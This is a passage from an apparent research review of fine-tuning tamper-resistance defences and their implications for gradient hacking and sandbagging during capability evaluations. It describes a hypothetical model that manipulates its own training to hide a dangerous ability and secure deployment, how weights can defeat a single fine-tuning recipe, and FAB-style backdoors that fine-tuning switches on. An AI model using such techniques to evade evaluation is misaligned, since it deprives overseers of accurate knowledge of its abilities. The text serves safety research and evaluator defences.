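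Zloczower and colleagues also repeat what Carlini and colleagues said about attacks on image models: few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. This may not hold for fine-tuning a very large model, where each step takes a lot of compute.

### Simulating longer attacks

Some defence researchers think the problem is that simulated attacks have been too short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) points out that Booster simulates one step and TAR simulates 64, while real attacks can last thousands. An update that protects a model after 64 attack steps may do little to protect it after 2,000.

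The paper puts a limit on how far the defender's update can differ from the ideal one. If the real attack has T steps and the simulated one has S, with S no greater than T, then for a small learning rate η

**relative error ≤ η × [M₋T + M₊G(T − S)] + smaller terms**

M₋ and M₊ are upper bounds on the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and G is an upper bound on the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the T − S term, which disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The M₋T term remains because the method leaves out the same curvature factors that TAR does. If ηM₋ is 0.01 and T is 2,000, this term alone is 20, but an update is sure to help only if the error is below 1. The formula therefore gives a reason to simulate longer attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that doing so will work.

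Simulating a long attack for every update takes a lot of compute. The paper's defence, PATCHER, instead runs a 300-step attack, records the total change in the weights as an attack vector δ, and reuses it for the next 1,000 updates. Each update lowers the loss on safe answers both at the current weights θ and at θ + δ. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

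After 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on data that was one-fifth harmful, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts. The figure was 56.0% with ordinary safety training, 57.4% with Booster and 91.2% with TAR. The TAR result is hard to interpret because PATCHER's developers gave TAR only 250 outer steps to match the other methods' training budgets, while TAR's main biosecurity model had 750. On Llama-3-8B, PATCHER substantially reduced compliance, from 90.7% to 56.4%, but the model still complied with more than half of the requests.

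Increasing the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 helped considerably, as the argument predicts. Further increases helped less, even though the test attack was still several times longer than the simulated one. The PATCHER paper suggests that simulated and real attacks diverge when they use different data, and that matching their lengths can't fix this.

PATCHER kept its advantage when the test attack ran longer, but the advantage was sensitive to other settings. The table shows average compliance across three sets of harmful requests. Learning rates are relative to the one in the main test.

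| Test attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| 5 times the learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| 10 times the learning rate | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Muon optimizer | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| LoRA, same learning rate | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| LoRA, 5 times the learning rate | 73.9% | 63.3% |

At the most damaging learning rate, PATCHER's advantage is about half as large as in the main test, so part of its apparent resistance came from the choice of learning rate. The rest remained in this small search. The low figures for Muon and for LoRA at the original rate are not evidence of resistance, because those attacks barely worked on the ordinary model either.

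PATCHER's developers acknowledge the weakness and propose simulating attackers with a wider range of learning rates and optimizers. But simulating longer or more varied attacks makes a real attack harder only if the resistance extends to the training length and settings the attacker chooses after release.

### Recovery without gradient training

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that methods without gradient training also recover refused behaviour from some models defended with TAR or SEAM. In those cases the defence had left the capability in place, so if fine-tuning fails on the same model, gradient masking is a likely reason. The methods worked less often on TAR than on the undefended model, so TAR may provide some protection against them too.

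*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that robustness to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves may have easier options than training it. A resistance ratio based only on fine-tuning, even if accurate for fine-tuning, can therefore overstate how hard it is to get harmful answers from the model.

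## What masked resistance would mean for gradient hacking

Developers build tamper-resistant models to stop outsiders from changing them, but they also fine-tune their own models to find out what those models can do. A model with a dangerous ability might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on tests for that ability. The developer can fine-tune a copy on some of the test questions with correct answers and score it on the rest. This method, called elicitation by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), should bring out the ability whether or not the model was hiding it, unless something about the weights makes the training fail.

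Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works well for recovering an ability that a model hides in a simple way. *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* (Krasheninnikov, 2024) describes models that imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few examples of good answers unlocked the hidden ability without the password, but those models had no protection against training.

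*Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) considers a model that does have some protection, because its behavior steers how gradient descent updates it. In one example, the model checks whether its objective has changed and fails badly if it has. Any change to the objective would then raise the loss, so the gradient points away from changing it.

*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) argues that when an SFT evaluation draws its training and test questions from the same source, the key assumption is that the model is not gradient hacking. Hubinger expects this to hold until models are well beyond human ability, because to gradient hack, a model would have to predict how changes to its own workings would affect its behaviour. He makes an exception for models that can edit their own weights or record commitments in a database. Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, exploration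 hacking, in which the model never tries the behaviour that training would reward. SFT avoids this by supplying examples of that behaviour.

### The argument from failed defences

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, cites the failures of tamper-resistant models as evidence that gradient hacking would be hard for current models. The post describes a hypothetical model of roughly human ability that has developed its own aims and wants to be deployed. The model knows its developer will fine-tune it on a dangerous ability and cancel the deployment if the ability appears. It therefore has to influence its own weights beforehand so that the fine-tuning fails.

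TAR's developers were looking for weights that resist fine-tuning, much as a gradient-hacking model would be, and they had far better tools. They could optimise the weights directly, choose the optimiser and data, and simulate the fine-tuning they wanted to defeat. A model can act only through its internal representations and outputs, which developers can use too. Yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo what TAR's developers produced. The post concludes that either no such weights exist or TAR can't find them. If developers can't make weights that resist fine-tuning, a model should find it harder still.

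Weights that resist fine-tuning exist, at least against someone who trains the file exactly as released. SpecDef produces them by adding layers and greatly enlarging some weights, and it is hard to see how a model could make those changes through its outputs. When Sakamoto and colleagues tried to train similar resistance into a small network, gradient descent never found it. Both results fit the idea that resistant weights exist but training rarely finds them.

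One caveat in the post is that today's defences may be poor compared with future ones. Another is that a model might develop its own aims early in training, whereas most defences are added after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* intervenes during pretraining and its effects last much longer, but it works by withholding knowledge, and a sandbagging model already has the knowledge it is hiding.

A developer could in principle copy any trick a model might use, so the claim that a model has fewer means is correct in that limited sense. But the developer would first have to think of the trick, and TAR is only one way of searching for tricks. The post addresses this by assuming that the model is not much more intelligent than the researchers, which becomes less safe to assume as models improve.

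Two commenters on the post agreed that gradient hacking during SFT would be hard, but were more worried about reinforcement learning, where a model's own outputs affect what it learns from. One suggested that a model could use exploration hacking to reach a state where even later SFT fails to change its behaviour. The other pointed to backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger and may be very hard to train away without knowing it. The post covers only SFT, so it doesn't address a model that prepared its resistance during earlier reinforcement learning.

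### Attempts to protect a network from gradients

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) explains why Hubinger's self-checking model might not work. Gradient descent measures only the slope at the current weights, so it can step into a nearby region where the loss is much higher. Later updates then remove whatever caused the increase. Gradient descent also updates every weight that affects the loss at once, including the weights that perform the check.

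The same essay allows for some exceptions, such as a protective mechanism that could survive an entire training run in a very flat region of the loss surface, where gradient descent makes little progress. Optimizers that correct for curvature would remove this protection, so it would depend on the developer's choice of optimizer, as it does in gradient masking.

One reply to Hubinger's 2019 post describes a failed attempt to build such protection. The commenter trained a network to misread one handwritten digit as another and tried to make the gradients zero on those digits, so that fine-tuning would leave the error in place. Fine-tuning still corrected the error, though the commenter had not tried very hard.

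Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, had more success with a very small network. He used meta-learning to find starting weights that made the network output a constant and resist being trained to output a sine wave. After 100,000 rounds of meta-learning, the output stayed flat through 70 steps of retraining. Hubinger replied that 70 steps was not many and that tuning the training settings would probably break the effect. Pope then tried 10,000 steps at a far higher learning rate, a different optimizer and a penalty on large weights, but the network did not learn the sine wave in any of these tests.

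This resistance was unusually robust, but it had a mundane cause, which was that the inputs to the last layer had all become negative and the network's activation function turns negative numbers into zero. Because no information passed through the layer, no gradient flowed back. Another commenter pointed out that this protects only parts of a network that do nothing, so it would be useless to a model hiding a working ability. Anyone who looked at the activations, as Pope eventually did, could also repair the layer before training. *Random alignment-related idea* proposes a more general experiment that would use meta-learning to train a small circuit to resist updates across many architectures and settings.

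### One training recipe or many

Hubinger's suggestion that Pope tune the settings points to a distinction that the argument from failed defences leaves out. An attacker who fails with one optimizer can try another, so a defence has to survive all of them. A sandbagging model has an easier task if the evaluator always uses the same recipe, meaning one fixed choice of optimizer, learning rate, schedule and length, because only that recipe has to fail. The LessWrong post doesn't make this point, but it follows from the definition of resistance. If C(θ, F) is again the lowest cost of a successful run among the recipes in F, then

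**C(θ, F) ≤ C(θ, {r}) for every recipe r in F**

TAR's failures show that the left side is fairly small when F includes many recipes. An evaluation that uses one recipe depends on the right side, which may still exceed the evaluator's budget.

The learning-rate tests by Rosati and colleagues include one such case. An evaluator who used only the lowest rate would have concluded that the TAR model knew little about biosecurity, but a higher rate soon brought the knowledge back.

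Masked resistance is therefore weak evidence that any weights resist gradient training in general, but it does show that weights can defeat a particular recipe and that meta-learning can find such weights. Because developers have partly succeeded at this easier task, the post's argument from their failures is less reassuring for an evaluation that uses only one recipe. The better reason to expect such an evaluation to work is that a model lacks the developers' tools. TAR needed hundreds of simulated attacks. A model would have to produce a similar effect through its outputs during ordinary training, and it would have to know or guess the recipe in advance.

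However, a sandbagging model would benefit if fine-tuning wrecked the copy being evaluated, because the copy would score low and the evaluator would deploy the undamaged original. Someone attacking an open-weight model, by contrast, needs the fine-tuned model to stay capable. Conjecture's argument about cliffs is less reassuring for evaluations, because gradient descent may need a long time to repair the damage. Some attacks on TAR that began with a spike in the loss had still not recovered the knowledge after 1,000 steps.

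Evaluators can guard against this with modest extra effort by trying several learning rates, warmup lengths and random seeds and keeping the best score. They should also check whether the training loss falls. A model that lacks an ability can usually still memorise the training answers, so a loss that stays high suggests that the optimizer is failing. A falling loss is less informative, since a model might memorise those answers and still hide the ability on new questions. Evaluators can also run the same recipe on a model deliberately made resistant. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* suggests using tamper-resistance methods to build test models for other kinds of interference with training.

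Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (January 2025) gives more ordinary reasons why SFT might miss an ability. A model may do better with strategies that no human would demonstrate, or SFT may need more examples than the developer has. If a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, a model could sandbag on one of the other five and training would never correct it. A model may also recognise its own text, and so imitate good answers during training but behave differently when it writes its own. A wider search over optimizers wouldn't fix most of these problems.

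### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

Meta-learning can also make fine-tuning produce a behaviour that isn't in the training data. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, trained models that behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. Their method, FAB, resembles TAR with a different goal. It simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions and minimises

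**meta-learning loss(θ) = loss on the planted behaviour at ft(θ)**

where ft(θ) is the set of weights after the simulated fine-tuning. FAB leaves out the same curvature factors as TAR. A separate term keeps the released model close to a normal one, and another encourages the planted behaviour after random noise has shifted the weights.

One version made models mention a fast-food brand in unrelated answers. A one-billion-parameter model did so 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 48.3% after a user fine-tuned it on medical questions. Another version weakened refusals. Before fine-tuning, a three-billion-parameter model was about as safe as the ordinary model, but fine-tuning on mathematics raised its rate of harmful answers to 94.7%, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary model.

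Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the user's settings for the advertising model. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the brand, averaged over five runs.

| User's fine-tuning | Medical data | Programming data | Mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Warmup added | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
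| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| One-fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Gloaguen and colleagues call this strong robustness, which seems overstated. The effect lasts through much longer training, but doubling the learning rate nearly removes it on two of the three datasets, and warmup cuts it by about half or more on all three. The result for plain gradient descent is harder to interpret, because those runs may hardly have changed the weights.

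The simulated fine-tuning was essential. With the noise but no meta-learning loss, the brand appeared in 0.2% of answers on every dataset. With meta-learning alone, the rates were 11.9%, 6.5% and 14.8%, and with both they were 40.1%, 12.1% and 29.9%. So not just any disturbance of the weights would have brought out the planted behaviour.

FAB has an easier task than a defence does. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that brittleness is a serious weakness in a defence, whereas an attack is dangerous even if it works on only some users. The training data also puts less pressure on a planted behaviour, since medical questions neither reward nor punish mentions of a restaurant in other answers, and so the gradient does little to remove them. In SFT elicitation, every training example pushes directly against the sandbagging. FAB did badly when the data pushed against it in this way, with the brand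 appearing in only 0.1% of the model's answers after fine-tuning on general instructions, which conflict with the advertising. FAB therefore shows that weights can steer what fine-tuning does, but not that they can withstand training that directly opposes the behaviour they protect.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that tests of a model's outputs can't reveal how it will respond to training. Replacing the weights W₁ and W₂ of two successive linear layers with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, for some invertible matrix A, leaves the output unchanged, since W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x, but changes the gradients. With the right choice of A, a single training step on harmless data can make the model produce a forbidden answer.

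Bakman and colleagues also trained language models to change their behavior after one such step, using an approach similar to FAB. One model gave safe answers to 95% of harmful requests before the step and 9% after it. A step on different examples from the same dataset had almost the same effect, but after a step on mathematics problems the model still answered safely 92% of the time. These models came from training that repeatedly simulated one particular update, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces models like them.
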